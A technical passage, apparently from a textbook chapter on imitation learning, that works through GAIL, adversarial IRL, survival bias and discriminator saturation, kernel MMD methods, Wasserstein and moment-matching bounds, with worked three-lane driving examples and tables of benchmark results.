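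$$\psi^*_{\mathrm{GA}}(\rho_E-\rho_\pi)=\max_{D}\sum_{s,a}\big[\rho_E(s,a)\ln D(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)\ln\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\big].$$

This is the log-likelihood of a classifier called the discriminator, where $D$ is the probability it assigns to a pair having come from the expert. Ho and Ermon used the opposite labels, but *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that most modern implementations label the expert 1, as here.

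Setting the derivative at each pair to zero gives the ideal discriminator,

$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)},$$

which is (0.25, 0.33, 0.70) on the three-lane road, with the expert at (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and the learner at (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). Putting $D^*$ back into the sum gives $2D_{\mathrm{JS}}(\rho_E,\rho_\pi)-2\ln2$, where

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(\rho_E,\rho_\pi)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_E\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(\rho_E+\rho_\pi),$$

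is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. (Ho and Ermon leave out the halves.) It compares each distribution with their average, so it is symmetric. It also never exceeds $\ln 2\approx0.693$, because the average gives every event at least half the probability that either distribution does. For the current learner it is 0.084. For a driver who always goes right it is 0.117, although the forward KL divergence for that driver is infinite.

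### The training loop

In practice, neural networks represent both the policy and the discriminator, and GAIL updates them in turn:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs.
2. Adjust the discriminator to raise $\ln D$ on the demonstrations and $\ln(1-D)$ on the new recordings.
3. Give each recorded pair the reward $-\ln(1-D)$.
4. Change the policy slightly to increase its expected total reward, and repeat.

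Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, train an image generator against a discriminator in the same way. The generator's image goes straight into the discriminator, so differentiating the discriminator's output gives the direction in which to change each pixel. But a driver's actions affect later states through dynamics that the learner does not know, so GAIL needs reinforcement learning to work out which actions led to expert-like states.

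The table shows GAIL's reward for the three lanes, along with two other common ways to turn $D$ into a reward.

| Lane | $D^*$ | $-\ln(1-D^*)$ | $\ln D^*$ | $\ln D^*-\ln(1-D^*)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.25 | 0.29 | −1.39 | −1.10 |
| Middle | 0.33 | 0.41 | −1.10 | −0.69 |
| Right | 0.70 | 1.20 | −0.36 | 0.85 |

As in feature matching, the best policy for any of these rewards overshoots by always taking the right lane, so the policy has to change in small steps as the discriminator adapts to it. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update changes the policy.

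Once the learner matches the expert, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere and GAIL's reward is 0.69 for every lane. A new learner could learn nothing from this reward, so the policy is the only useful product.

### A discriminator that keeps the reward

The ideal discriminator compares two probabilities, and the learner can compute one of them, because it knows how likely its own policy is to take each action. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, built that probability into the discriminator and used the maximum entropy model for the other:

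$$D(\tau)=\frac{e^{r(\tau)}/Z}{e^{r(\tau)}/Z+q(\tau)}.$$

Here $q(\tau)$ is the probability of trajectory $\tau$ under the learner's policy, and training adjusts only the reward $r$ and the constant $Z$. The dynamics contribute the same factor to both probabilities, so they cancel. Three steps show that a GAN with this discriminator performs the same updates as guided cost learning.

First, the value of $Z$ that best fits the data makes the weights $(P_E(\tau)+q(\tau))\,D(\tau)$ sum to 1, where $P_E$ is the expert's distribution. This is the sampling estimate of the normalising constant, computed from an equal mixture of demonstrations and learner trajectories. Second, the gradient of the discriminator's log-likelihood with respect to the reward's parameters $\theta$ is

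$$\sum_\tau P_E(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta r(\tau)-\sum_\tau\big(P_E(\tau)+q(\tau)\big)D(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta r(\tau).$$

The second sum is a weighted average that estimates the mean of $\nabla_\theta r$ under the maximum entropy model, so the whole expression is the expert's average minus the model's, as before. Third, a policy reward of $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$ equals $r(\tau)-\ln Z-\ln q(\tau)$. Averaged over the policy's trajectories, this is the expected reward plus the policy's entropy, minus the constant $\ln Z$. The maximum entropy policy maximises the same quantity.

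On the three-lane road, adding $\ln q$ to the last column of the table gives (−2.30, −1.61, −0.36), the maximum entropy reward found earlier. When the learner matches the expert, $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$ is zero and $\ln q$ equals the same three numbers, so the reward can still be recovered. GAIL's discriminator does not separate $r$ from $q$, so its reward cannot be recovered this way. Adversarial IRL (AIRL) later built a practical algorithm on a discriminator that does separate them.

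If the learner can compute $q$, it could instead maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations, which is behavioural cloning. Finn and colleagues argued that a policy too simple to reproduce the expert would then average over the expert's options, as in the example of the parked lorry. They argued that a flexible reward can steer such a policy away from the implausible behaviour between those options.

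### Few demonstrations, millions of steps

In 2016, Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to running with a humanoid that has 17 control inputs. The experts were policies that TRPO had trained on each task's true reward. Each demonstration supplied only about 50 state-action pairs. The baselines were behavioural cloning and neural-network versions of Abbeel and Ng's feature matching and Syed and Schapire's game. The table gives average returns on six of the tasks, using the smallest number of demonstrations for each.

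| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | Cloning | Feature matching | Game | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 |
| Hopper | 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 |
| Walker | 4 | 6,717 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 |
| Ant | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |
| Reacher | 4 | −4.1 | −11.0 | | | −67.2 |

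GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. Cloning improved with more data, scoring 3,719 on HalfCheetah with 25 demonstrations, but it scored only 5,661 on Humanoid with 240 demonstrations. On Ant, the two methods with linear rewards did worse than random actions. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL only on Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves to a target. A small entropy bonus improved GAIL's score on Reacher to −32.4, and Ho and Ermon left the entropy term out for every other task.

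The sparse recordings favoured GAIL. Researchers following this protocol keep one time step in 20. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) say the purpose is to make the problem harder, and they report that cloning is competitive when trajectories are complete.

GAIL also needed many environment steps, 25 million on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant, and 75 million on Humanoid. TRPO needed about as many to train the experts from the true reward. A physical robot taking ten steps a second would need 29 days to take 25 million steps.

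Kostrikov and colleagues cut the number of steps about tenfold on average by storing old experience and reusing it to train both networks. Their discriminator therefore compares the expert with a mixture of all the learner's past policies. In theory this requires a correction for how often the current policy would visit each state-action pair, but the method worked without it.

Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a cloned policy would speed up learning considerably. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) tested this by training more than 500,000 agents and found very little benefit in most environments. The cloned policy usually deteriorated quickly because its first updates relied on an untrained discriminator and an untrained value estimate.

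### Rewards for surviving or giving up

The three reward formulas in the lane table rank the lanes in the same order. But their signs matter when the learner can influence how long an episode lasts, because the learner implicitly receives zero reward after the episode ends.

This driving example is adapted from one by Kostrikov and colleagues. The expert goes from A to B and then from B to the destination, where the episode ends. The learner turns back once at B, so it travels A, B, A, B, destination. The move from A to B makes up half of each driver's moves, so an ideal discriminator gives it $D=0.5$, and GAIL's reward is 0.69. The final move makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the learner's, which gives $D=2/3$ and a reward of 1.10. Turning back gets zero because the expert never does it. With $\gamma=0.99$, the detour has a higher discounted return than the direct trip,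 2.44 compared with 1.78.

The reward $\ln D$ has the opposite fault. It is always negative, so a walking robot whose episode ends when it falls can get a higher total reward by falling immediately. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these two effects survival bias and termination bias, and recommends rewards that can take either sign, such as $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$. Kostrikov and colleagues found that even with this reward the learner may end episodes early, because the discriminator easily recognises it in the first stages of training and most rewards are then negative.

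Survival bias can make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant output of 0.5 on Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. Without any demonstrations, the agent scored about 1,000, which was roughly a third of the expert's score and higher than the score from cloning.

They fix this by modelling what happens after an episode ends. Each finished episode moves to an absorbing state, which it never leaves, and the discriminator learns a reward for that state too. If the expert's episodes end at the destination, the agent earns a reward for being there because that matches the expert's behaviour, so it is no longer penalised for arriving early. In two tasks with a simulated robot arm, GAIL's original reward failed completely with 600 human demonstrations, whereas the repaired method learned quickly.

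Orsini and colleagues confirmed this on the tasks with variable episode length. Without an absorbing state, $-\ln(1-D)$ did much better than the other rewards, which suggests that survival bias accounted for much of its advantage. That advantage disappeared once they added the absorbing state.

### Discriminators that learn the wrong difference

A discriminator can use any difference between the recordings, whether or not it concerns the task. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained simulated robot arms from camera images, with 100 human demonstrations per task. GAIL could learn to lift a red block, but it failed when two irrelevant blocks were also on the table. The discriminator had memorised the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations. It scored those demonstrations near 1, but scored new demonstrations by the same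 people below 0.5.

The problem gets worse as the learner improves. At first, the discriminator can easily distinguish the learner from the expert by its clumsiness. Once the learner lifts the block properly, only irrelevant differences remain, so the reward depends on things the learner cannot control. Stronger general-purpose regularisation may not help, because the discriminator needs the block positions to judge the task.

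Żołna and colleagues used the first ten frames of each episode, before anything relevant to the task has happened. If the discriminator can distinguish expert from learner on these frames, it must be using an irrelevant cue, so their method reverses its training on them until it no longer can. With the extra blocks present, this raised the best score in the first 12 hours from about 30 to about 180, out of 200. Both versions also ended the learner's episodes early once it began to succeed, so that successful behaviour remained a sign of the expert. The method requires the designer to identify data in which expert and learner differ only in irrelevant ways.

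### When the discriminator is too good

Suppose the expert always drives in the right lane and the learner always in the left. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is at its maximum, $\ln2$, and it stays there if the learner moves to the middle lane, even though that is closer to the expert. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) proved more generally, for GANs, that if two distributions do not overlap, a perfect discriminator exists and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. This problem is called saturation. In GAIL, such a discriminator gives all the learner's behaviour a reward near zero, so the reward does not distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

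With legged robots, the discriminator can still saturate early because of defects in the reference motion. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *PDM* that converting recordings of human motion to the robot's body can make the feet slide or sink into the ground. The discriminator can recognise the reference motion by these defects, which no real robot could reproduce. They therefore train a second policy to follow the reference motion in the simulator, and use its physically possible trajectories as the expert's samples. In their simulations, the discriminator no longer saturated early.

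Other remedies restrain the discriminator or its reward. Orsini and colleagues found that spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change, was the best regulariser overall, but standard dropout and weight decay were almost as good. On the four easiest tasks, a well-tuned learner did very well without a regulariser. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* describes clipping GAIL's reward, which grows without limit as $D$ approaches 1, but Orsini and colleagues saw only small gains from this. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) found a new reward function that stays between 0 and 1, and suggests that GAIL is unstable partly because it rewards near-random behaviour.

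An unsaturated discriminator does not prove that the learner is imitating well. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a table-top ball game, the discriminator was right only 55 to 60% of the time, close to the 50% that theory predicts for perfect imitation, but the learner played badly. In *TAD* (2026), a combination of changes reduced saturation for a robot policy, but the policy's success rate stayed near the baseline, at 26.2%. Even a random-noise reward briefly produced a 42% success rate during training, so a temporary peak is also weak evidence.

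Comparisons with other methods depend heavily on tuning. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) gave several algorithms the same tuning budget on four simulated robots. GAIL averaged 13 on Hopper and −863 on HalfCheetah, against 1,006 and 509 for cloning. They did not use absorbing states, and their reinforcement learning algorithm sometimes fell well short of the demonstrations even with the true reward, so GAIL was not the only weak component. Orsini and colleagues obtained far better results from the same family of methods, but they chose the settings using the true reward, which is unavailable in a real imitation problem. In *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026), GAIL did well on one task but was unstable and rarely succeeded on the others.

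Arulkumaran and Lillrank advised trying non-adversarial methods first. The best of the newer methods they compared computes its reward with a fixed kernel, a function that measures how similar two state-action pairs are, so it has no discriminator to train.

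## Kernels and the largest detectable difference

A kernel is a function $k(x,x')$ that measures how similar two state-action pairs are. On the three-lane road, suppose each lane has similarity 1 with itself, 0.5 with a neighbouring lane and 0.1 with the lane two away. The learner can compute each lane's reward as its average similarity to the expert's choices minus its average similarity to the learner's own choices. The expert's frequencies are again (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and the learner's are (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). The left lane's average similarity to the expert's choices is $0.1+0.2\times0.5+0.7\times0.1=0.27$. Its average similarity to the learner's choices is 0.53, so its reward is −0.26. The middle lane gets −0.10 and the right lane 0.28.

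The learner overuses the left and middle lanes by the same amount, so feature matching with one feature per lane penalises them equally. The kernel penalises the middle lane less because that lane resembles the right lane, which the learner uses too little.

### The witness function

No other reward of the same size separates the expert from the learner by more than this one, provided that we measure size in a way that suits the kernel. A kernel defines a space of functions, which consists of the weighted sums $f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x)$ and their limits. The squared norm of such a sum is

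$$\|f\|^2=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j),$$

and a valid kernel never makes this negative. Functions that change sharply between similar points have large norms. On the road, a reward of (0, 0.5, 1) has norm 1.01, but a reward of 1 for the middle lane alone has norm 1.35.

The mean embedding of a distribution $p$ is the function $m_p(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p}[k(x',x)]$, the average similarity of $x$ to samples from $p$. The average of any $f$ in the space under $p$ equals the inner product $\langle f,m_p\rangle$. The largest difference in average that a function of norm at most 1 can show between expert and learner is therefore

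$$\mathrm{MMD}(\rho_E,\rho_\pi)=\max_{\|f\|\le1}\langle f,\,m_E-m_\pi\rangle=\|m_E-m_\pi\|.$$

This is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the function that attains the maximum points in the direction of $m_E-m_\pi$. It is called the witness function, and apart from its scale it is the reward computed above. Expanding the squared norm gives a formula that needs only kernel values:

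$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y),$$

with $x,x'$ drawn from the expert and $y,y'$ from the learner. On the three-lane road this is 0.184, so the MMD is about 0.43.

Kim and Pineau used the MMD in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Imitation Learning* (2013) to teach a robot to move among people with fewer demonstrations and safer exploration. In *Imitation Learning via Kernel Mean Embedding* (2018), Kim and Park replaced the distance in Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm with the MMD. This changed the class of rewards from linear functions whose weights have length at most 1 to all functions of norm at most 1 in a kernel's space. The guarantee still holds. If the true reward has norm $B$, the learner's value differs from the expert's by at most $B\cdot\mathrm{MMD}/(1-\gamma)$. For the reward (0, 0.5, 1) and one choice per trip, the bound is 0.43 and the actual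 difference is 0.3.

### From matching averages to matching distributions

The linear kernel $k(x,x')=\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$ recovers feature matching. Its mean embedding contains only the feature expectations, and the witness function is proportional to $(\mu_E-\mu(\pi))\cdot\phi(x)$, which is the reward in the projection method. A polynomial kernel of degree $d$ also compares averages of products of up to $d$ features.

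If a single feature has the values 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right, a learner with frequencies (0, 0.4, 0.6) matches the expert's average, so the MMD between them is zero under the linear kernel. A kernel of degree 2 detects the difference, because the average of the squared feature is 0.70 for the learner and 0.75 for the expert. With the similarities 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the MMD is 0.15.

A kernel is characteristic if the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/\sigma}$ is characteristic even for continuous states and actions, so a learner that brings its MMD to zero has matched the expert's whole occupancy measure.

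The MMD can also give a useful signal when the expert and learner distributions don't overlap, where the Jensen-Shannon divergence saturates. If the expert always drives in the right lane and the learner moves from the left lane to the middle, the MMD falls from 1.34 to 1.00. The witness function already rewards this move while the learner is in the left lane, with values proportional to (−0.9, 0, 0.9) for the left, middle and right lanes.

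### Training without a discriminator

Kim and Park called their algorithm generative moment matching imitation learning. It has no reward network:

1. Run the current policy and record $N$ state-action pairs $x_1,\dots,x_N$.
2. Give each recorded pair $x$ the reward
$$r(x)=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}k(x_j^E,x)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}k(x_i,x),$$
where $x_1^E,\dots,x_M^E$ are the expert's pairs.
3. Improve the policy slightly with TRPO, the method that GAIL used, and repeat.

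The sum over expert pairs rewards the learner for visiting places like those the expert visits, and the sum over its own pairs penalises it for concentrating on a few of them. In principle, later steps should count for less because of the discount, but Kim and Park weighted all steps equally because this was simpler and made a negligible difference.

Small policy steps matter here, as in GAIL. If the policy changes slightly, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ falls by about twice the increase in average reward. Moving 1% of the learner's trips from the left lane to the right raises the average reward by 0.0054 and lowers $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ by 0.0106. Jumping to "always right" overshoots, and the next reward is highest for the left lane.

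The kernel is a sum of two Gaussians, whose bandwidths $\sigma$ come from the data. The broader one uses the median squared distance among pairs from the expert and the untrained policy, so it can guide a learner that is still far from the expert's behaviour. The narrower one uses the median among the expert's pairs alone and detects finer differences. Each Gaussian equals $e^{-1}\approx0.37$ at its median distance. Kim and Park kept these bandwidths on every task.

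Computing one reward requires a kernel value for every stored pair, so the computation for a batch grows with the square of its size. A batch of 10,000 pairs requires 100 million values for the learner's own term alone. On a graphics processor, Kim and Park's program still took about as long overall as GAIL. The MMD also shows how well imitation is going, which a discriminator's loss does poorly.

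### Nine control tasks and a retest

Kim and Park tested the method on Ho and Ermon's nine simulated tasks, with the same network architectures and TRPO settings. The largest task, Humanoid, has 376 observed variables. Like GAIL, the kernel method performed nearly as well as the expert, while cloning and the two methods with linear rewards again did poorly on many of the robots.

GAIL's performance dropped markedly on Reacher, Walker and Ant when it had only four demonstrations. The kernel method's did not, and the kernel method's advantage reached 41%. Kim and Park suspected that GAIL did worse because its discriminator had far fewer expert examples than learner examples and saturated when the two sets barely overlapped. GAIL was also sensitive to the discriminator's learning rate, a setting the kernel method does not have.

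The kernel method needed fewer iterations on most tasks. It also remained stable when it made five policy updates per batch, reweighting the old samples to account for the changed policy. GAIL made no meaningful progress on many tasks when it reused data this way. However, the comparison used Ho and Ermon's original GAIL, without later remedies such as spectral normalisation.

The comparison by Arulkumaran and Lillrank, in which GAIL did so badly, provides an independent check. The table gives average returns.

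| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 571 | 787 | 1,078 | 1,107 |
| Cloning | 629 | 509 | 1,006 | 220 |
| GAIL | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
| Kernel method | 591 | 226 | 1,193 | 645 |
| Random expert distillation | 403 | −1,374 | 641 | 548 |

The kernel method was the only newer method that worked consistently, although cloning beat it on Ant and HalfCheetah. On Hopper, the kernel method needed 14.5 gigabytes of memory, compared with 0.6 for GAIL, and it took a third longer to train. Random expert distillation avoids this overhead by training one network to reproduce the outputs of another, randomly initialised network on the expert's data. Where their outputs differ, the learner is probably far from anything the expert did. The reward is therefore lower there, but it has no term for crowding.

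That term may not always be necessary. Arulkumaran and Lillrank made it optional in the kernel method, and automatic tuning switched it off on two of the four robots. They suggested tuning the weights of the two terms instead of fixing both at 1.

### When the kernel measures the wrong things

A fixed kernel cannot be adjusted to reflect which variables matter. If a driving recording includes the colour of the sky, a Gaussian kernel counts differences in colour alongside differences in following distance. Kim and Park also warned that the MMD distinguishes distributions less well as the number of dimensions grows, and expected this to cause problems with camera images.

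In high dimensions, a Gaussian kernel can give nearly every pair of points about the same similarity. Suppose the points' coordinates are independent draws from a normal distribution, and the bandwidth is set to the median squared distance between pairs. In two dimensions, 95% of the kernel's values lie between 0.005 and 0.96. In 393 dimensions, the total for the humanoid's states and actions, 95% lie between 0.32 and 0.42. A real robot's joints move together, so the effective number of dimensions is smaller.

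*Variational Adversarial Kernel Learned Imitation Learning* (Yang, Vereshchaka and colleagues, 2020) trains the kernel to make the MMD between expert and learner as large as possible, and the policy to make it small. One version applies a Gaussian kernel to features that a neural network computes. A more flexible version also learns the shape of the kernel. To prevent overfitting, an encoder adds noise to each state-action pair, and training penalises how much information the encoder passes on. The table gives average returns for the flexible version and for GAIL with and without a similar information limit.

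| Task | Expert | GAIL | GAIL with information limit | Fixed kernel | Learned kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,502 | 2,215 | 2,198 | 2,099 | 2,340 |
| Ant | 2,434 | 1,780 | 2,016 | 2,127 | 2,349 |
| Walker | 972 | 477 | 257 | 706 | 735 |
| Humanoid | 232 | 79 | 120 | 95 | 199 |
| Humanoid Flagrun | 281 | 34 | 159 | 112 | 263 |

The learned kernel helped most on the two humanoid tasks, where the fixed kernel reached only about 40% of the expert's return. Limiting information also improved GAIL on these tasks, so it probably accounts for some of the learned kernel's gain. Learning the kernel makes training adversarial again, because an inner search must find the kernel before the witness function can be computed in closed form.

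The kernel's shape matters too. In *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings*, Qu, Li and Zhang (2026) studied a learner that cannot act in the environment and has one expert recording without actions, plus a large set of mostly mediocre trajectories. They trained a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data, on 32-step stretches of the mediocre trajectories and used its internal representation to measure distance. The reward for a stretch depends on its distances $d$ to its ten nearest neighbours in the expert's recording. This reward has no crowding term, so it is only the attracting half of a witness function.

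With a Gaussian kernel, the rewards for expert and mediocre behaviour bunched together, because a Gaussian is almost flat at small distances. The logarithmic function $-\log(1+d)$ is steepest there, so it kept the rewards spread out, and training was more stable and reached higher scores. Distances in the learned representation also gave higher scores than distances between raw states in all 12 combinations of four robots and three datasets. On Walker, with 30 expert trajectories hidden in the dataset, the score rose from 80 to 108.

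The learned representation could still be misleading. On a door-opening task with data from a cloned policy, the method scored 11, while a competing method scored 101. Qu and colleagues suggested that the representation may place a failed attempt close to a successful one because both are at the same stage of the task.

### Other classes of test functions

The MMD belongs to a larger family. An integral probability metric (IPM) is the largest difference in average that any function in a class $\mathcal F$ shows between two distributions:

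$$D_{\mathcal F}(\rho_E,\rho_\pi)=\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[f]\Big).$$

Choosing the class amounts to deciding which rewards the expert might plausibly have. On the three-lane road, four choices give the following results:

| Functions allowed | Witness function | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in the lane features, weights of length at most 1 | (−0.41, −0.41, 0.82) | 0.49 |
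| Norm at most 1 under the lane kernel | (−0.61, −0.23, 0.65) | 0.43 |
| Values between 0 and 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.40 |
| Change of at most 1 per lane | (0, 1, 2) | 0.60 |

The last row is the Wasserstein distance. It also equals the least work needed to turn the learner's distribution into the expert's, where the work of moving a share of the trips is that share times the distance moved. Here, 0.2 of the trips move two lanes and 0.2 move one lane, so the total work is 0.6.

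Searching for the best function leads back to adversarial training. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) works with the transport plan instead. The best plan depends on the whole episode, so the learner could compute it only at the end. The paper therefore uses a greedy plan, which matches each step with the nearest expert pairs that earlier steps have not used up. The reward is higher when the match is closer.

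Suppose the expert visited positions 0 and 3, and the learner visits 2 and then 5. The greedy plan matches 2 with 3 and must then match 5 with 0, for a total distance of 6. The best plan matches 2 with 0 and 5 with 3, for a total of 4. The greedy cost is never below the true distance, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on that distance. Using up the expert's pairs also has the same effect as the crowding term, because a learner that stays in one good place soon runs out of nearby matches.

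The method outperformed Discriminator-Actor-Critic, the GAIL variant that reuses old experience, on four of six simulated robots, matched it on Walker and did worse on Reacher. Discriminator-Actor-Critic needed fewer environment steps on three of the six. On Humanoid, with one demonstration thinned to every twentieth step, the learner scored over 7,000, which means that it ran. Other work had counted a score of 5,000 as solving the task, but a robot can reach that score by standing. Dadashi and colleagues used a fixed distance, with each variable divided by its standard deviation in the demonstrations, so a hand-chosen distance can work even when there are many dimensions.

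### How a mismatch grows over a long trip

An IPM bounds the loss in value if its class contains the true reward. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, extended this idea to compare whole families of imitation methods. A moment is the average of some function under a policy, and a learner can match moments of rewards or of action values. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is what a driver can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. The value gap over $H$ steps can be written in terms of these values:

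$$V(\pi_E)-V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big(Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)}\,Q^\pi(s_t,a)\Big)\Big].$$

Every state in this formula comes from the expert's trips, so a learner can work from recordings alone. But an action value can be as large as $H$, while a reward is at most 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the remaining mismatch per step, as a fraction of the largest value the functions can take. The worst-case losses, up to constants, are:

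| Moments matched | What the learner needs | Loss | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Recordings and the environment | $\varepsilon H$ | GAIL, kernel methods |
| Action values in the expert's states | Recordings only | $\varepsilon H^2$ | Behavioural cloning |
| Expert's action values in the learner's states | The environment and an expert to query | $\varepsilon uH$ | DAgger |

Here $u$ is the cost of one mistake, as in the analysis of DAgger, but taken over every reward in the class. Swamy and colleagues proved that the bounds for the first two rows cannot be improved.

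Their example is a cliff, where one wrong action ruins the rest of the trip. Suppose the learner makes this mistake at the first of 100 steps on 10% of trips. Comparing the learner with the expert in the expert's states gives a mismatch of 0.1 at the first step, or 0.001 per step on average, yet the learner loses about 10 steps per trip on average. Reward matching also counts the time at the bottom of the cliff, so its mismatch is about 0.1 per step.

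Reward matching has a better bound but requires a harder search. With five actions and ten steps, a learner may have to consider nearly 10 million action sequences, compared with only 50 options when it chooses separately at each step of the expert's route.

The 2021 paper also introduced AdRIL, a kernel version of reward matching. It compares the expert's trajectories with all the learner's past ones, and it did better than GAIL in every environment tested.

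### Matching the noise in the recordings

These bounds assume that the expert's moments are known. A learner that estimates them from $N$ demonstrations may match sampling noise. Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues (2022) proved in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* that this can give a reward-matching learner a loss of order $H/\sqrt N$, even in a problem with two states and two actions.

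Their construction also works for driving. An expert joins a motorway, and the traffic sends the car into the left or right lane with equal probability for the rest of the trip. The learner could instead steer left deliberately. Suppose 55 of 100 recorded trips end up on the left. Cloning copies the one action in the recordings and so reproduces the expert exactly. A matching learner can reproduce the 55% by steering left on 10% of trips and leaving the rest to the traffic. This adds a small mismatch with the recordings at the first step but removes one from every later step. If only the right lane gives reward, the learner loses 5% of the trip's maximum reward relative to the expert.

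Cloning avoids this problem, but its own worst case is of order $H^2/N$. Rajaraman and colleagues designed MIMIC-MD for problems with finitely many states, and replay estimation extends it to continuous ones. It runs a cloned policy in a simulator, keeps the parts of those trips where cloning is reliable, and uses the recordings for the rest. The learner then matches this smoother estimate. In the motorway example, the simulated trips would divide almost equally between the lanes, so the learner would have little reason to steer left.

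With finitely many states, the loss of replay estimation is at most of order $H^{3/2}/N$, as with MIMIC-MD, and also at most of order $H/\sqrt N$, ignoring logarithms and the number of states. On simulated walking and hopping robots with added noise, replay estimation did better than matching the raw recordings.

### Witness rewards for single cells

A witness function can train any generator that learns from rewards, even without an expert or a sequence of actions. *PerturbCellRL* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied one to models that predict how a drug or a genetic edit changes gene activity in a population of cells. Measuring a cell destroys it, so nobody can observe the same cell before and after treatment. The generator has to match the distribution of treated cells, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each generated cell.

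The score is the cell's average distance to other generated cells minus its average distance to real treated cells. It is the witness function for the energy distance, which is $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ with $k(x,y)$ replaced by $-\|x-y\|$. Wu and colleagues proved that a small policy-gradient step on this score, with the score held fixed during the step, reduces the energy distance. The same property makes small steps safe in Kim and Park's algorithm.

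The method reduced the MMD of an already trained generator by 15 to 21% across four tests on genetic edits and drug combinations. With a different generator, it reduced the MMD by 37% on edits that were absent from the training data for that type of cell. For these figures, the method also used two rewards for individual cells, but the witness reward alone gave the lowest MMD in all four of the original tests. On the genetic data, one measure of how well predictions for different edits can be told apart became slightly worse.

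Wu and colleagues added the other two rewards because the energy distance is insensitive to a few bad samples. It scales with the square of the share of bad cells, so if 5% of cells come from a completely wrong distribution, the energy distance is 0.25% of what it would be if all of them did. The same holds for $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ in imitation, so a driver who copies the expert on 95% of trips and crashes on the rest can still have a low score.

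## How much the choice of divergence matters

Divergences computed from the density ratio $u=\rho_E/\rho_\pi$ give very different values for the driver who copies the expert on 95% of trips and crashes on the rest. If the expert never crashes, the forward KL divergence is about 0.05 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence about 0.02, but the reverse KL divergence is infinite. All three are zero only when the learner matches the expert exactly, so the choice between them matters when the learner cannot match the expert or has not yet done so.

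### The reward that follows the gradient

An f-divergence averages a function of the density ratio over the learner's behaviour:

$$D_f(\rho_E\,\|\,\rho_\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,f\big(u(s,a)\big),$$

where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$. The choice $f(u)=u\ln u$ gives the forward KL divergence and $f(u)=-\ln u$ gives the reverse.

To see how the learner should change, differentiate with respect to how often it visits one state-action pair. This frequency appears twice, as the weight and inside the ratio, so

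$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\rho_\pi}\Big[\rho_\pi\, f\Big(\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_\pi}\Big)\Big]=f(u)-u f'(u).$$

The learner descends this slope, so its reward is the negative of that slope, $u f'(u)-f(u)$. It holds the reward fixed for a small policy step and then recomputes it, as in GAIL and the kernel methods.

The learner has only samples, so it does not know $u$. The variational form of the divergence gets around this. For any function $T$ of state and action,

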